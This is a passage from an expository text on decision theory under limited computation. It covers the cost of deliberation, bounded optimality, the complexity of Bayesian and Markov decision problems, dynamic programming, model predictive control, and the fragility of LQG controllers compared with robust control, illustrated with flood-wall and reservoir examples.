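Suppose going left is worth 10, going right is worth 8, and calculating first reduces either value by 1. If the agent gives each result of the calculation a probability of 0.5, calculating is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 7 = 8, and she would do better to go left at once. Even if she is certain that the calculation will send her left, it is worth only 9. A survey of the river can be worth paying for because its result depends on the river, whereas the result of this calculation depends only on her own probabilities and utilities.

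The conclusion seems absurd because we picture someone who does not yet know which turning is worth 10. If she thinks Left and Right are equally likely to be the better one, going either way is worth 9 to her. Calculating is worth 10 minus its cost, so it is worthwhile whenever the cost is less than 1. But a perfect Bayesian cannot be unsure in this way. The laws of probability require her to be certain of everything that follows from what she is certain of, so she never gains by calculating. If someone offers her £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds, an example from the chapter *Bounded Rationality* in Schwarz's textbook, she will immediately say "181 and 457".

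Schwarz considers two responses. One is that calculating is a way of deciding between left and right, so it should be compared with other ways of deciding, such as trusting one's instincts, rather than with going left or right. In the example, trusting an instinct that is right half the time is worth 9, while calculating, which reduces the payoff by 0.5, is worth 9.5, so calculating can be the better choice.

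This response requires the agent to choose how to decide. If she needs a way of making that choice, she must choose that too, and so on without end. Nobody makes an infinite series of choices before turning at a fork, so the regress has to stop somewhere. But if she can adopt a way of deciding without first choosing how to choose it, it is hard to see why she could not go left in the same way. Schwarz is unconvinced by the response, though he leaves open whether someone could rescue it. In a comment below the post, he notes that Joseph Halpern's models of costly computation seem to be a version of it, since their agents choose an algorithm before making an ordinary choice.

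The other response accepts the argument but limits it to perfect agents. Someone who gains by calculating either does not know her own probabilities and utilities or has incoherent probabilities. If she does not know them, it is unclear how she could calculate with them. If her probabilities are incoherent, it is unclear that she should maximise expected utility, so we cannot use that rule to decide whether she should calculate. Schwarz concludes that we first need a good model of agents with limited powers.

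Bales answered a similar regress by distinguishing the criterion of rightness from the procedure for deciding, but that distinction helps less here. He could say that an act was right whether or not anyone had worked out that it was. When the criterion uses the agent's own probabilities and those probabilities conflict, whether an act is right is not independent of whether anyone has worked it out.

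In everyday life the regress stops at habits, plans and instincts that nobody chooses afresh each time. *Bounded Rationality* points out that someone who has decided to walk to the shop need not reconsider at every step. If she attaches some disvalue to abandoning a plan, following it will usually maximise her expected utility without further thought. This works well if her habits and plans are good, but we still need to know what makes one decision-making habit better than another.

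### From actions to programs

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian treat this as a design problem. They begin with a chess program that searches every line of play to the end. It would find the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on time. The program could instead choose the best computation to perform before each move, taking into account the time it would use. I. J. Good, who proved the theorem about free evidence, called this *type II rationality*. But choosing the best computation also takes computation, and is often harder than choosing the move.

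Russell and Subramanian therefore stop asking for the best action, or the best deliberation before an action, and ask for the best program. For a machine M, let L(M) be the set of programs it can run. A program has *bounded optimality* if it solves

maximise over l in L(M): Σ_E p(E) · V(l, M, E)

Here p(E) is the probability of environment E, and V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when program l runs on machine M in that environment. Slow programs need no separate penalty, because the consequences of their delay already affect V. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. Most do not play chess, but at least one must have the best expected results against a given set of opponents under tournament rules. Some program therefore always meets this standard, whereas no program can play perfect chess on an ordinary computer.

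The designer does the maximising. The utility function defines her problem, but the program need not contain it, just as a thermostat need not represent the trade-off between comfort and fuel. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a machine has three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine scores nothing if it has not finished any procedure by then. The expected score is 0.16 for running only the fastest procedure, 0.25 for only the middle one, and 0.21 for only the slowest, which finishes in time on just three occasions in ten. Running all three in order also has an expected score of 0.25. Russell and Subramanian suggest that a mail sorter has deadlines like this, since it must read each address before the next letter arrives.

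This stops the program's regress but does not cover the designer's deliberations. The formula leaves out her time, and she needs probabilities for the environments her machine will meet, much as Simon's seller needed the distribution of offers. She has some advantages over the seller, since she can spend months on a program that will sort millions of letters and can test it on real mail before installing it. But she cannot test 2 to the power 2²⁶ programs, and Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot yet identify the best one for chess. Bounded optimality is therefore another criterion, for programs, and the designer still needs a procedure for finding a good program.

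Russell and Subramanian find a similar idea in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department might admit doctoral students. Dennett compared whole admissions procedures instead of individual decisions and concluded that the best one may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

### Putting a price on thought

Other theories keep the maximisation but subtract a price for thinking. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, reviews several of them, including Christopher Sims's work on rational inattention, in which an agent with limited capacity decides what information to take in. *Information-theoretic bounded rationality* measures effort by how far the agent's choices depart from a default. If she would otherwise choose option a with probability q(a), she picks new probabilities p(a) to maximise

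Σₐ p(a) U(a) − λ Σₐ p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)]

where λ is the price of information. The solution makes p(a) proportional to q(a) multiplied by e raised to the power U(a)/λ. With Left worth 10, Right worth 8, an even default and λ = 1, she goes left 88% of the time, for a net value of 9.43. Going left every time would be worth 9.31 after the information cost, and tossing a coin would be worth 9. Occasional mistakes are therefore part of the optimal policy. They become rarer as information gets cheaper.

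The expected utility formula covers many kinds of agent, but it does not measure how much computation a particular program needs. Whether White can force a win from a given chess position is a yes-or-no question, so the answer contains at most one bit of information, but finding it may require an enormous search. Bounded optimality accounts for that search because it specifies the machine and the program.

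Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) bring the idea closer to psychology with *resource-rational analysis*, which treats human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. A mental shortcut is rational if no alternative available to the mind offers a better balance of accuracy and effort. The psychologist does the maximising to predict how people will think, and people need not have solved the problem themselves. Liu reports that Jian-Qiao Zhu and Griffiths applied the approach to belief updating in 2026. Depending on how one represents the effort of thinking, the best policy may be a heuristic or a weaker response to new evidence than Bayes' rule requires.

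An engineer can usually find out what her computer can do, but a psychologist has to infer what the brain can do and how many resources each operation uses, partly from the behaviour she wants to explain. If she can adjust her estimates of resource use freely, she can make almost any bias look optimal, much as a defender of expected utility theory can excuse any inconsistency by redescribing the outcomes. The approach is convincing only if she measures resource use independently or uses the same estimates to predict behaviour in new tasks.

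### How hard the calculation can be

Liu proves that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast approximation can always come close to the Bayesian answer. The agent in his model knows the possible states, their probabilities, the available actions and their utilities. She also knows exactly how her evidence arises, because she has the program that takes the state and some random inputs and produces a signal. She sees one signal and must choose the best action. She isn't told how likely each signal is in each state, so she must work that out from the program.

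Suppose the town's flood warnings come from a weather simulation of this sort with 100 random yes-or-no inputs. To find exactly how often a severe flood produces a red warning, the council might have to run the simulation 2¹⁰⁰ times. A particular simulation may have shortcuts, but Liu shows that no fast method works for all such simulations unless one action is best in every state. (A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) No wall is cheapest in all three kinds of flood, so the result applies to the council.

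His proof encodes a hard counting problem in a single signal. The evidence can leave the agent's probabilities extremely close to the point where the best action changes. Which side of that point they fall on may depend on whether more than half of all possible inputs make a logical formula true, and computer scientists believe that no fast general method can decide this. The problem arises even when only two signals are possible.

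Accepting a slightly worse choice does not help if the agent wants a guarantee after every signal. No fast, deterministic method can guarantee a larger fraction of the ideal payoff than she could secure by ignoring the evidence and always taking the same action. If we score each wall by what would remain of a 250-million budget, always building Medium secures at least 89% of the best possible score, and no fast, deterministic method can guarantee 90%. With a 300-million budget, always building Medium secures 91%. The percentage changes because ratios depend on the zero of the utility scale, which expected utility theory treats as arbitrary. An engineer who reports that her method is "within 10% of optimal" should therefore state which zero point she is using.

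The agent's prospects are better if she cares about average performance, accepts a small chance of failure, and knows that the number of possible signals is not too large. She can then run the program many times for each state, count how often each signal appears, and treat the frequencies as probabilities. Halving the shortfall from the ideal average takes roughly four times as many runs. Engineers routinely use this kind of simulation, and Liu's result helps to justify it. But a good average across all warnings does not guarantee a good decision after each one, which matters to a town if its simulations cover the rare red warning worst.

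Liu's negative results concern the worst case, so they do not show that the council's problem is hard. If its warnings come from a river gauge with a long record, the probabilities may be easy to estimate. Many problems also have a structure that makes them easier, such as variables that do not affect one another. *Bounded Rationality* describes how computer scientists exploit this, often letting the system adjust its precision to the stakes.

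## Planning for every contingency or deciding as events unfold

So far the town has made one choice and then waited to see what the river does. Many decisions come in a series, and each one affects the options for the next. A town that builds a low wall can raise it after a bad winter, and a reservoir operator decides each day how much water to release. Someone facing such a series can decide in advance what to do in every situation that may arise, or decide each step when she gets there.

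In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage sums up planning ahead with the proverb "look before you leap" and deciding as events unfold with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". In his example, a cook with five good eggs in a bowl must decide whether to break in a sixth, which may be rotten. If it is, the omelet is ruined and he must decide what else to have for breakfast. Savage treats this apparent second decision as part of the first. The option "break it into the bowl" becomes several options, such as "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong". Each such option is a *policy*, a rule that fixes an action for every situation that may arise. Choosing a policy is a single decision, however long the policy takes to carry out.

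Statisticians had practical reasons for thinking this way. Savage reports that most experimenters gathered their data and only then asked a statistician what to conclude. The statisticians thought this showed a lack of foresight and wanted to plan the experiment and its analysis together.

### Small worlds

Taken to its limit, looking before you leap means choosing one policy for the rest of your life, down to the smallest detail. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" because it is far beyond human powers. People cannot even plan a picnic or a game of chess that way. He thought that when people cross a bridge on coming to it, they confine their attention to a *small world*, a problem simple enough to look before they leap within it. He could give no rule for choosing small worlds, and considered it a matter of judgement and experience. Bloch (2007), in *Comment on "Making Decisions in Large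 Worlds" by Ken Binmore*, likewise finds the distinction between small and large worlds hardly formal or precise.

In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), the economist Ken Binmore argues that later Bayesians were wrong to drop the restriction. He points out that Savage's axioms require only consistency, and consistent beliefs can still be wrong. Physicists keep both quantum theory and relativity, although the two conflict where they overlap, because each makes accurate predictions in its own domain. So consistency is valuable only if it serves some further purpose.

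In a small world, an agent can plan for every contingency. On Binmore's reading of Savage, she imagines each course that events might take and asks what she would then believe. Her answers will probably conflict, so she adjusts them until they are consistent, giving more weight to the judgements she trusts most. She chooses her starting probabilities only after this adjustment, so that they summarise all the adjusted beliefs and she can use Bayes' rule to recover each one when she needs it.

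Someone who has not gone through the possibilities has no such guarantee. If something happens that she never considered, she has good reason to think again, and her new beliefs need not be the ones Bayes' rule would have produced from the old. A Bayesian might reply that she should have kept a spare state for "something else", but to use it in the flood-wall table, the council would need to know what each wall would cost in circumstances nobody has described. Binmore asks only that we stop treating Bayesian decision theory as the one rational way to decide in every situation. He doesn't claim to have a better general method.

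Chess is a small world in one sense but not in another. Binmore counts any game as a small world, almost by definition, but Savage thought chess was already too big. The rules determine every possible position, so nothing unforeseen can happen, but there are far too many positions for anyone to work through. Planning can therefore fail because the list of contingencies is too long or because something is missing from it. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* gives an easy and a hard example from engineering. A manufacturer can use geometry to be sure that a soup can uses the least tin possible. The designer of a flight control system cannot be sure that a design is the best possible, because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain.

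### Working backwards

If the agent can list every contingency, *dynamic programming* can find the best policy without comparing every policy one by one. Suppose a reservoir holds two units of irrigation water, and its channel can deliver one unit a season. Farmers pay 3 for a unit in spring and 4 in autumn. In summer they pay 8 if the weather is dry and 1 if it is wet, and the two are equally likely. No more water flows in, and water left over after autumn is worthless.

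The operator starts with the last season and works back, a procedure called *backward induction*. For each amount of water, she finds the most she can expect to earn from that point on:

| Units stored | Autumn | Dry summer | Wet summer | Summer, before the weather is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 8.5 |

A single unit is worth 4 in a wet summer because she should save it for autumn instead of selling it for 1. In spring, selling one unit brings in 3 and leaves one unit worth 6, for a total of 9, while keeping both is worth 8.5. The best policy is therefore to sell one unit in spring and the other in summer if the summer is dry, or in autumn if it is wet.

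The *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, states the general rule:

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · Vₜ₊₁(s′) ]

Here Vₜ(s) is the value of being in state s at time t, r(s,a) is the immediate reward for action a, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the expected value of the state that follows.

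With 100 water levels, ten possible releases and thirty days, there are 10³⁰⁰⁰ policies, but backward induction examines only 30,000 combinations of day, level and release. However, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of reservoirs, a problem Bellman called the "curse of dimensionality". Ten reservoirs with 100 levels each have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, joint states. A computer that processed a billion states a second would need more than 3,000 years to go through them once, and it would have to do so for every day of the plan.

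### When part of the state is hidden

So far the operator has also been able to see everything that matters. A real operator might have a gauge for the water level but none for how wet the ground is upstream. The best release then depends on the whole history of readings, because each reading is evidence about the ground. If the gauge reads only "high" or "low", thirty daily readings can form more than a billion histories.

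Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how much harder this makes the problem. In a *Markov decision process*, the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the action. If the agent always sees the state, methods that are fast relative to the size of the problem can find the best policy. These methods don't help with ten reservoirs, because a full description of the problem lists all 10²⁰ states. The paper also shows that splitting the work among many processors probably cannot speed it up dramatically.

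They proved that the problem is *PSPACE-complete* when part of the state is hidden. This means that it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that no fast method solves every problem of this kind. Even after unlimited advance computation, there is probably no efficient way to carry out the best policy step by step. If the agent receives no observations, the problem is only *NP-complete*, which is probably easier because the plan is just a list of actions and doesn't have to cover every possible history of observations.

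An engineer might look for the best policy that is short enough to store rather than the best policy overall, much as bounded optimality compares only the programs that a machine can run. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that this is probably easier but still hard. Even computing the expected reward of a given small policy is as hard as deciding whether most inputs make a formula true, which is the question in Liu's proof.

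These results about hidden states assume a limited number of steps. Without a limit, no algorithm can decide, for every planning problem, whether some plan has more than a given probability of success. Nor can any general algorithm approximate the highest achievable probability. A planner who discounts later rewards can still find a nearly optimal plan by ignoring everything beyond some distant date, but she must then solve a long problem with a limited number of steps. Like Liu's results, these theorems concern the worst case, so a particular reservoir may still be easy to run.

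### Solving the problem again at every step

These difficulties do not arise in one important family of problems, in which a system responds linearly to its controls, its costs are quadratic and its disturbances follow a normal distribution. The best policy is then to estimate the state and multiply the estimate by a fixed matrix. This policy covers infinitely many states, some of them only partly observed, yet it can be written on one page. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) reports that this method, known as LQG control, caught on in fields such as aerospace but had little effect on refineries and chemical plants. This was partly because the formula ignores equipment limits, such as a valve that is already fully open, and a plant often makes the most money when it runs at those limits.

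Engineers in those industries developed *model predictive control* instead. At each interval, perhaps once a minute, the controller measures the plant and uses a model to predict how the plant will respond to a series of adjustments over a limited period, the *prediction horizon*. It finds the series with the best predicted result, subject to the plant's limits, and makes only the first adjustment. At the next interval it measures the plant again and calculates a new series.

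The controller needs actions only for the states that the plant reaches. With a single weather forecast, it can plan thirty days of releases for ten reservoirs by choosing 300 numbers from one starting point, instead of finding a value for each of 10²⁰ states. Shell's engineers first applied their version of the method in 1973. By the end of 1999, Qin and Badgwell had received reports of more than 4,600 applications from suppliers of the software, over twice as many as five years earlier. Two-thirds of those they could classify were in oil refining. The total is rough because each supplier decided what to count as one application, which might be a controller for an entire chemical plant or an engine controller sold in thousands of copies. In a 2011 review of process control, Craig, Aldrich and colleagues mention more than 1,000 installations by one major supplier, a figure too narrow to compare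 with the earlier total.

A short horizon can mislead the controller. Suppose the reservoir's operator looks only one season ahead and gives leftover water no value. She sells one unit in spring and the other in summer, even when the summer is wet and the unit brings in only 1, so she earns 7.5 on average instead of 9. Looking two seasons ahead would correct the mistake. She could also add a *terminal value*, an estimate of what the state at the end of her horizon is worth. (Engineers, who usually minimise costs, call it a terminal cost.) If she values each leftover unit at 4 before autumn, she earns 8 on average, but she keeps too much water because she overlooks the limit on how much the channel can carry. If she used the exact values in the table, she would earn 9 while looking only one season ahead, because she would be solving the Bellman equation.

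A *terminal constraint* rules out some end states. Suppose the operator must finish the summer with at least one unit in store. Her best plan is to keep both units in spring, then sell one in summer and one in autumn, which earns 8.5 on average. If she looks only one season ahead, she sells a unit in spring, has to hold the other through the summer even if the price is high, and earns only 7. The constraint could still be worthwhile if the town might need the water to drink. Qin and Badgwell report that engineers in industry generally choose a horizon long enough to include the lasting effects of every planned adjustment. Some controllers also penalise a plan whose last control setting is far from its long-run target, and one product switches itself off if the plan would leave the plant too far from where it should settle.

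### What re-solving can gain

If the model is right and computation takes no time or resources, no procedure does better than the best complete policy, by the model's own measure. Any procedure an operator follows leads her to some action, or some random choice of actions, in each situation. Her behaviour therefore amounts to a policy or a random mixture of policies, and the best policy is at least as good as any of them. Re-solving the exact problem each season, with every later season included, would give her the same 9.

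| Procedure | Average revenue |
|---|---|
| Best complete policy | 9 |
| Solve again each season, using the average summer price | 8.5 |
| Look one season ahead, valuing leftover water at 4 a unit | 8 |
| Look one season ahead, giving leftover water no value | 7.5 |

The operator who uses the average summer price, 4.5, keeps both units in spring to sell in summer and autumn. She overlooks the advantage of seeing the weather before deciding what to do with a single remaining unit. Replacing an uncertain quantity with its average does no harm in the linear and quadratic problems described above, but here it costs her 0.5.

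Re-solving can lead to such losses, but it can also save computation and take account of events that the model left out. Suppose the operator has sold one unit in spring and learns, during a wet summer, that the channel will close for repairs in autumn. Under her original policy, she would keep the last unit to sell in autumn, when no sale will be possible. If she adds the closure to the model and solves it again, she sells the unit for 1. She could have covered the closure in her original policy if she had thought of it.

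Re-solving and a complete policy both respond to measurements, though it is easy to credit only re-solving with this. If a leak empties half the reservoir, the operator can look up what the policy says to do with the remaining unit. She needs a new calculation only if the leak changes what she should expect later. Only a fixed schedule, such as "sell in summer and autumn", ignores what she observes.

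### When deciding again does worse

Deciding afresh can also be harmful, especially when other people act on what they expect the agent to do. Suppose developers would gain 10 by building houses on the flood plain if the town built a wall to protect them. The wall would cost the town 30, and without it the expected damage to the houses would be 50. The council wants the land to stay empty, so it announces that it will never build the wall. But once the houses are there, a council that decides afresh will spend 30 to prevent 50 of damage. The developers foresee this and build, leaving the town and developers together 20 worse off than if the land had stayed empty. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, and flood plains are one of their standard examples.

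If a law prevented the council from ever building the wall, the developers would stay away. The best policy therefore includes an instruction the council would not want to follow if the occasion arose. Backward induction cannot find this policy, because it starts from the last decision, where building the wall is better. The reservoir case was different because the weather did not depend on what anyone expected the operator to do.

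When an expected utility maximiser's choices have no such effect on others, she doesn't need to bind herself. As long as her utilities stay the same and she updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule, the best plan at the start remains best at every stage she thought she might reach. People who violate the independence axiom lack this assurance. In the Allais problem, for example, someone may prefer $2,500 on 33 tickets out of a hundred to $2,400 on 34. Suppose she will first learn whether her ticket is one of the 34 that could win, and can then choose between the prizes. She plans to choose the $2,500. But if she learns that her ticket is one of the 34, she must choose between a certain $2,400 and a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500, and she may now prefer the certain money. If she takes it, she has carried out the plan she originally liked less.

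Defenders of independence regard this as a strong argument for the axiom. Opponents of the axiom can answer that she should stick to her plan, but they must then explain why she should choose the $2,500 at a point when she would rather have the $2,400.

Frequent re-solving has a more ordinary drawback in factories, where people work alongside the controller. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (2015), describe a paper machine on which two steam pressures control moisture at two points. When one pressure reaches its limit, a predictive controller lets the moisture at the first point drift off target to bring the second closer. Separate controllers would keep the first point on target and leave the second where it was. Operators who are used to separate controllers may think the new one has overreacted and turn it off. Forbes and colleagues suggest showing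 operators the path the controller predicts. The controller will discard most of that plan a minute later, but operators can use it to judge whether the current adjustment makes sense.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* helps explain why the two ways of thinking about a decision feel so different. In *selection*, a process can try many candidates, find out how good each one is and keep the best, and only the final choice counts. In *control*, every step counts because there is only one path through the world, as with a guided missile, which cannot fly several routes and keep the one that hit the target.

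The flood-wall table presents a choice as selection. The council can compare all the walls and their costs for as long as it likes before anything happens. Someone used to choices of this kind naturally asks which option is best. The operator of a chemical plant has a control problem. She cannot undo the last hour to see whether another valve setting would have been better, so she naturally asks what to do next, given the plant's current state.

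Good controllers often contain selection. A chess program plays one move at a time, but chooses each move by searching through many possible continuations. Model predictive control also searches among simulated futures before it adjusts a valve. Demski points out that the search can be only as good as its model, while we judge the controller by what happens in the world. A controller can therefore score perfectly in its model and still run the plant badly.

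Demski is unsure how deep the distinction between selection and control goes. A gambler who tries several slot machines to find out which pays best is sampling a set of options that her choices do not change, which resembles selection. But she wins or loses real money on every trial, so Demski classes it as control. He also considers whether selection and control might be two ways of analysing the same thing. An engineer who tests a thousand controller designs in simulation is selecting among them, although each design is for a machine that will get only one run at the real plant.

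## When the exact optimum rests on an inexact model

A *model error* is a difference between the model used to make a choice and the world in which the choice takes effect. In the 1970s, control engineers discovered that a small model error can do a lot of harm. Even in a problem they could solve exactly, the best design for a nearly correct model could be far from the best design for the plant.

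### Minimising expected cost exactly

The problem was linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, the LQG method of the previous section. The plant's state x depends linearly on its previous value and on the input u, and a random disturbance w also pushes it about. Sensors give a measurement y, which includes random noise v:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ  and  yₜ = C xₜ + vₜ

The matrices A, B and C describe the plant, and the disturbance and noise follow normal distributions. The designer wants the lowest long-run average of

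E[xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ]

The first term penalises the plant's deviation from its target, and the second penalises the effort of correcting it. The designer sets the weights, Q and R. Minimising the expected total is expected utility maximisation with the sign reversed.

The solution has two parts. A *Kalman filter* keeps an estimate x̂ of the state. At each step it predicts the next state from the model and corrects the prediction by a multiple, L, of the gap between the actual measurement and the expected one. The controller then multiplies the estimate by a fixed gain, K, exactly as it would if the estimate were certain:

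x̂ₜ₊₁ = A x̂ₜ + B uₜ + L(yₜ − C x̂ₜ)  and  uₜ = −K x̂ₜ

The designer can calculate K from the cost weights and, separately, L from the noise levels. The estimate can replace the state for the same reason that Simon's factory needed only the mean of future demand. If the model is right, no other way of using the same measurements has a lower expected cost.

Early attempts to apply the theory went badly. *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997) describes a classified study in which an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. Another study, of the F-8C Crusader aircraft, concluded that engineers would have to use common sense to modify designs based on pure theory. In theory, a sufficiently accurate model would yield a stable and optimal controller, but there was no standard for how accurate the model had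 to be.

### Margins that disappear

Engineers had an older way to ask that question. A controlled system is *stable* if deviations from its target die out, and its *stability margin* is how far the real system can differ from the model before deviations grow instead. Let m be the input's true effect divided by its effect in the model, so that m = 1.1 if a valve has 10% more effect than the designer thought.

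When sensors measure the whole state, the optimal controller has large stability margins. As Safonov and Fan recount, P. K. Wong proved in a 1975 master's thesis at MIT that it stays stable if m falls to a half or rises without limit, even if several inputs are wrong at once. Safonov and Michael Athans showed a year later that it also tolerates lags of up to 60 degrees, a sixth of a cycle. The cost formula doesn't require these margins, so they looked like an added benefit of optimality. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margins are guaranteed when a filter has to estimate the state.

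He proved it with a plant that has only two states and runs in continuous time:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w
y = x₁ + v

Without control, both states grow exponentially. The disturbance w has intensity σ, the measurement noise v has intensity 1, and the cost is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². A designer who assumes that m = 1 finds that the best input is −f times the sum of the two estimated states. Her filter corrects each estimate by d times the gap between the measured and predicted values of x₁. The two gains are

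f = 2 + √(4 + q)  and  d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Doyle showed that the system can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)df > 0  and  d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

Suppose that q and σ are both 60, so both gains are 10. The first condition is then 101 − 100m > 0, which requires m < 1.01, and the second is 16 + 200(m − 1) > 0, which requires m > 0.92. (These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and a full stability test raises the lower limit to about 0.93.) An input 1% stronger than in the model therefore brings the system to the limit of stability. If it is 2% stronger, deviations eventually double about every 16 units of time and the long-run cost is infinite.

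| q and σ | Each gain | Stable range of m, state estimated | Stable range of m, state measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4 | 0.92 to 1.06 | above 0.5 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.93 to 1.01 | above 0.2 |
| 9,600 | 100 | 0.990 to 1.0001 | above 0.02 |

The difference arises because the filter predicts the effect of each input on the assumption that m = 1. If the real input is stronger, the estimate is wrong, the controller bases its next input on that estimate, and the error feeds back through the loop. The upper limit on m is 1 + 1/(df), so it approaches 1 as either gain rises. A designer who puts more weight on keeping the state near its target raises f, and one who expects larger disturbances raises d. In Doyle's example, these changes make the design more fragile, although he remarked that engineers often regarded them as ways to make a design less sensitive.

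The fragility comes from minimising an expected cost that does not penalise it, rather than from the algebra used to find the optimum. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, converted Doyle's plant to time steps of a tenth of a second, with q and σ at 1,000. The optimal controller became unstable if the input was 0.07% too strong. They then minimised the same expected cost by gradual improvement from 30,000 random starting points, as a learning program might, without building the plant's equations into the controller. The best controller found had an expected cost 8.3% above the optimum and became unstable if the input was 1.1% too strong.

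### How far the example generalises

An engineer might reply that sensible weights would avoid the trouble, which is true of some plants but not of Doyle's. His plant is peculiar because the same disturbance hits both states equally, and no choice of q and σ keeps it stable if the input is more than 6.25% too strong. If the disturbance instead enters only where the input does, in the second state, the choice of σ matters a great deal. With q and σ at 1, the system is stable only when the input is between 0.91 and 1.08 times its assumed strength. If the designer raises σ to a million, that range becomes 0.52 to 6.05, not far from what she would get by measuring both states.

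Doyle suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, though the real disturbance may be far smaller than the design then assumes. Engineers later developed the idea into a method called *loop transfer recovery*. The designer enters probabilities she does not believe, because they lead to a controller she trusts. She uses the expected cost formula to generate designs and judges them by another standard.

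A much simpler controller can also do better on this plant. A *PID controller* sets the input from the current error, the running total of past errors and the error's rate of change. An engineer can tune one to keep Doyle's plant stable for any m above a third. However, it tolerates a delay of only 0.08 time units, compared with 0.13 for the LQG controller with q and σ at 1. It also multiplies rapid measurement noise by about a thousand, so under the model's idealised noise its expected cost is infinite, which is the worst possible result by the criterion Doyle's designer was using.

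The replies show that good weights can often avoid the problem, but there is still no guarantee. In Venkataraman and Seiler's example of a simplified flexible aircraft, the optimal controller had a margin of less than 1% by a combined measure of gain and lag. Anyone who uses LQG control, or a predictive controller that estimates the state in the same way, has to check the margins of each design.

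### Designing for a set of models

*Robust control* builds that check into the design. The engineer specifies a set of plants, such as all those whose input strength is within 30% of the model's, and looks for one controller that keeps every plant in the set stable. If several controllers do so, she can choose the one with the best worst-case performance. With J(K,P) as the cost of controller K on plant P, she solves

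minimise over K: the maximum of J(K,P) over all P in the set

A simpler problem illustrates the drawback. A ship is 10 metres off its line. A push of size u moves it m·u metres back towards the line, and the penalty is the square of the remaining distance. The model gives m = 1, but the true value could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.

| Push | Cost if m = 0.5 | Cost if m = 1 | Cost if m = 2 | Average cost at probabilities ¼, ½, ¼ |
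|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, best for the model | 25 | **0** | 100 | 31.25 |
| 8, best worst case | 36 | 4 | **36** | 20 |
| 7.2, best on average | 41 | 7.8 | 19 | **19** |

The robust choice is 8, which leaves the ship 6 metres short of the line at one extreme and 6 metres past it at the other. It reduces the worst-case loss from 100 to 36. If the model was right, the designer accepts a loss of 4 for protection she did not need.

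In real systems the price depends on how hard the plant is to steer. *H-infinity control*, the best-known robust method, limits how much the controlled system can amplify any disturbance. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) compares such a controller with the ordinary optimum on a plant that matches the model exactly. When sensors measure the whole state, the extra average cost is at most proportional to

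σ_w² / (γ⁴ν)

Here σ_w² is the variance of the disturbance, γ is the amplification that the controller permits, and ν is small if the input has little influence on some part of the state. Halving γ raises this limit sixteenfold. The expanded version, *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023), shows that if the plant is hard both to steer and to observe, the two difficulties compound. For some plants, no controller is robust. The engineer then has to change the plant, perhaps by adding a sensor, which is an option outside any optimisation over controllers.

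A Bayesian can reply that the fault lay in the model Doyle's designer used. By leaving m out, she gave a probability of 1 to m = 1, which no engineer believes. On this view, she should have given m a range of values with probabilities and optimised again, as in the last row of the ship table. Venkataraman and Seiler did something close to this. During training they multiplied the input by a random number between 1 − b and 1 + b, and minimised the average cost over both these variations and the noise. As b rose from 0 to 0.4, the margins widened and the cost on the original plant increased. But they recommended choosing b for the margin it gives, whereas a Bayesian would choose it to match her beliefs.

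They also warn that adding disturbances in training does not replace varying the input's strength. In Doyle's example, the margins shrink as the disturbance grows. In the ship example, a random gust adds the same variance to the final position whatever the push, so the best push is unchanged. Uncertainty about m adds a variance of u² times the variance of m, which makes large pushes riskier and favours smaller ones.

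I think the Bayesian is right about Doyle's controller. If there is any chance that m is above 1.01, the controller's expected long-run cost is infinite, so anyone who admits that chance must reject it. But the same reasoning can rule out every linear controller. Suppose the designer gives m a normal distribution. Some of the probability then falls near m = 0, where the input is too weak for any given linear controller to stabilise the plant. Every linear controller therefore has an infinite expected cost, and the designer cannot use expected cost to rank them. She must either cut off the distribution or limit the loss. If she cuts off the distribution, her most important decision is where to cut it, much as a robust designer's most important decision is which plants to include. A complete Bayesian solution would also involve learning about m from the plant's responses, but the exact LQG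 solution does not extend to that problem.

### How much data the optimum needs

Engineers usually estimate at least part of a model from data, so they can reduce model error by running more experiments. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, calculated how quickly this helps. Once there are enough experimental runs, N, the expected cost in excess of the true optimum is at least

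Tr(H·F⁻¹) / (4N)

for some plant close to the one in question, whatever method turns the data into a linear controller. H measures how sharply the cost rises when the designer's estimates are wrong, and F measures how much one run reveals about the unknown quantities. (Tr, the trace, adds up the effects of the different unknowns.) Errors therefore matter most when they are both costly and hard to detect.

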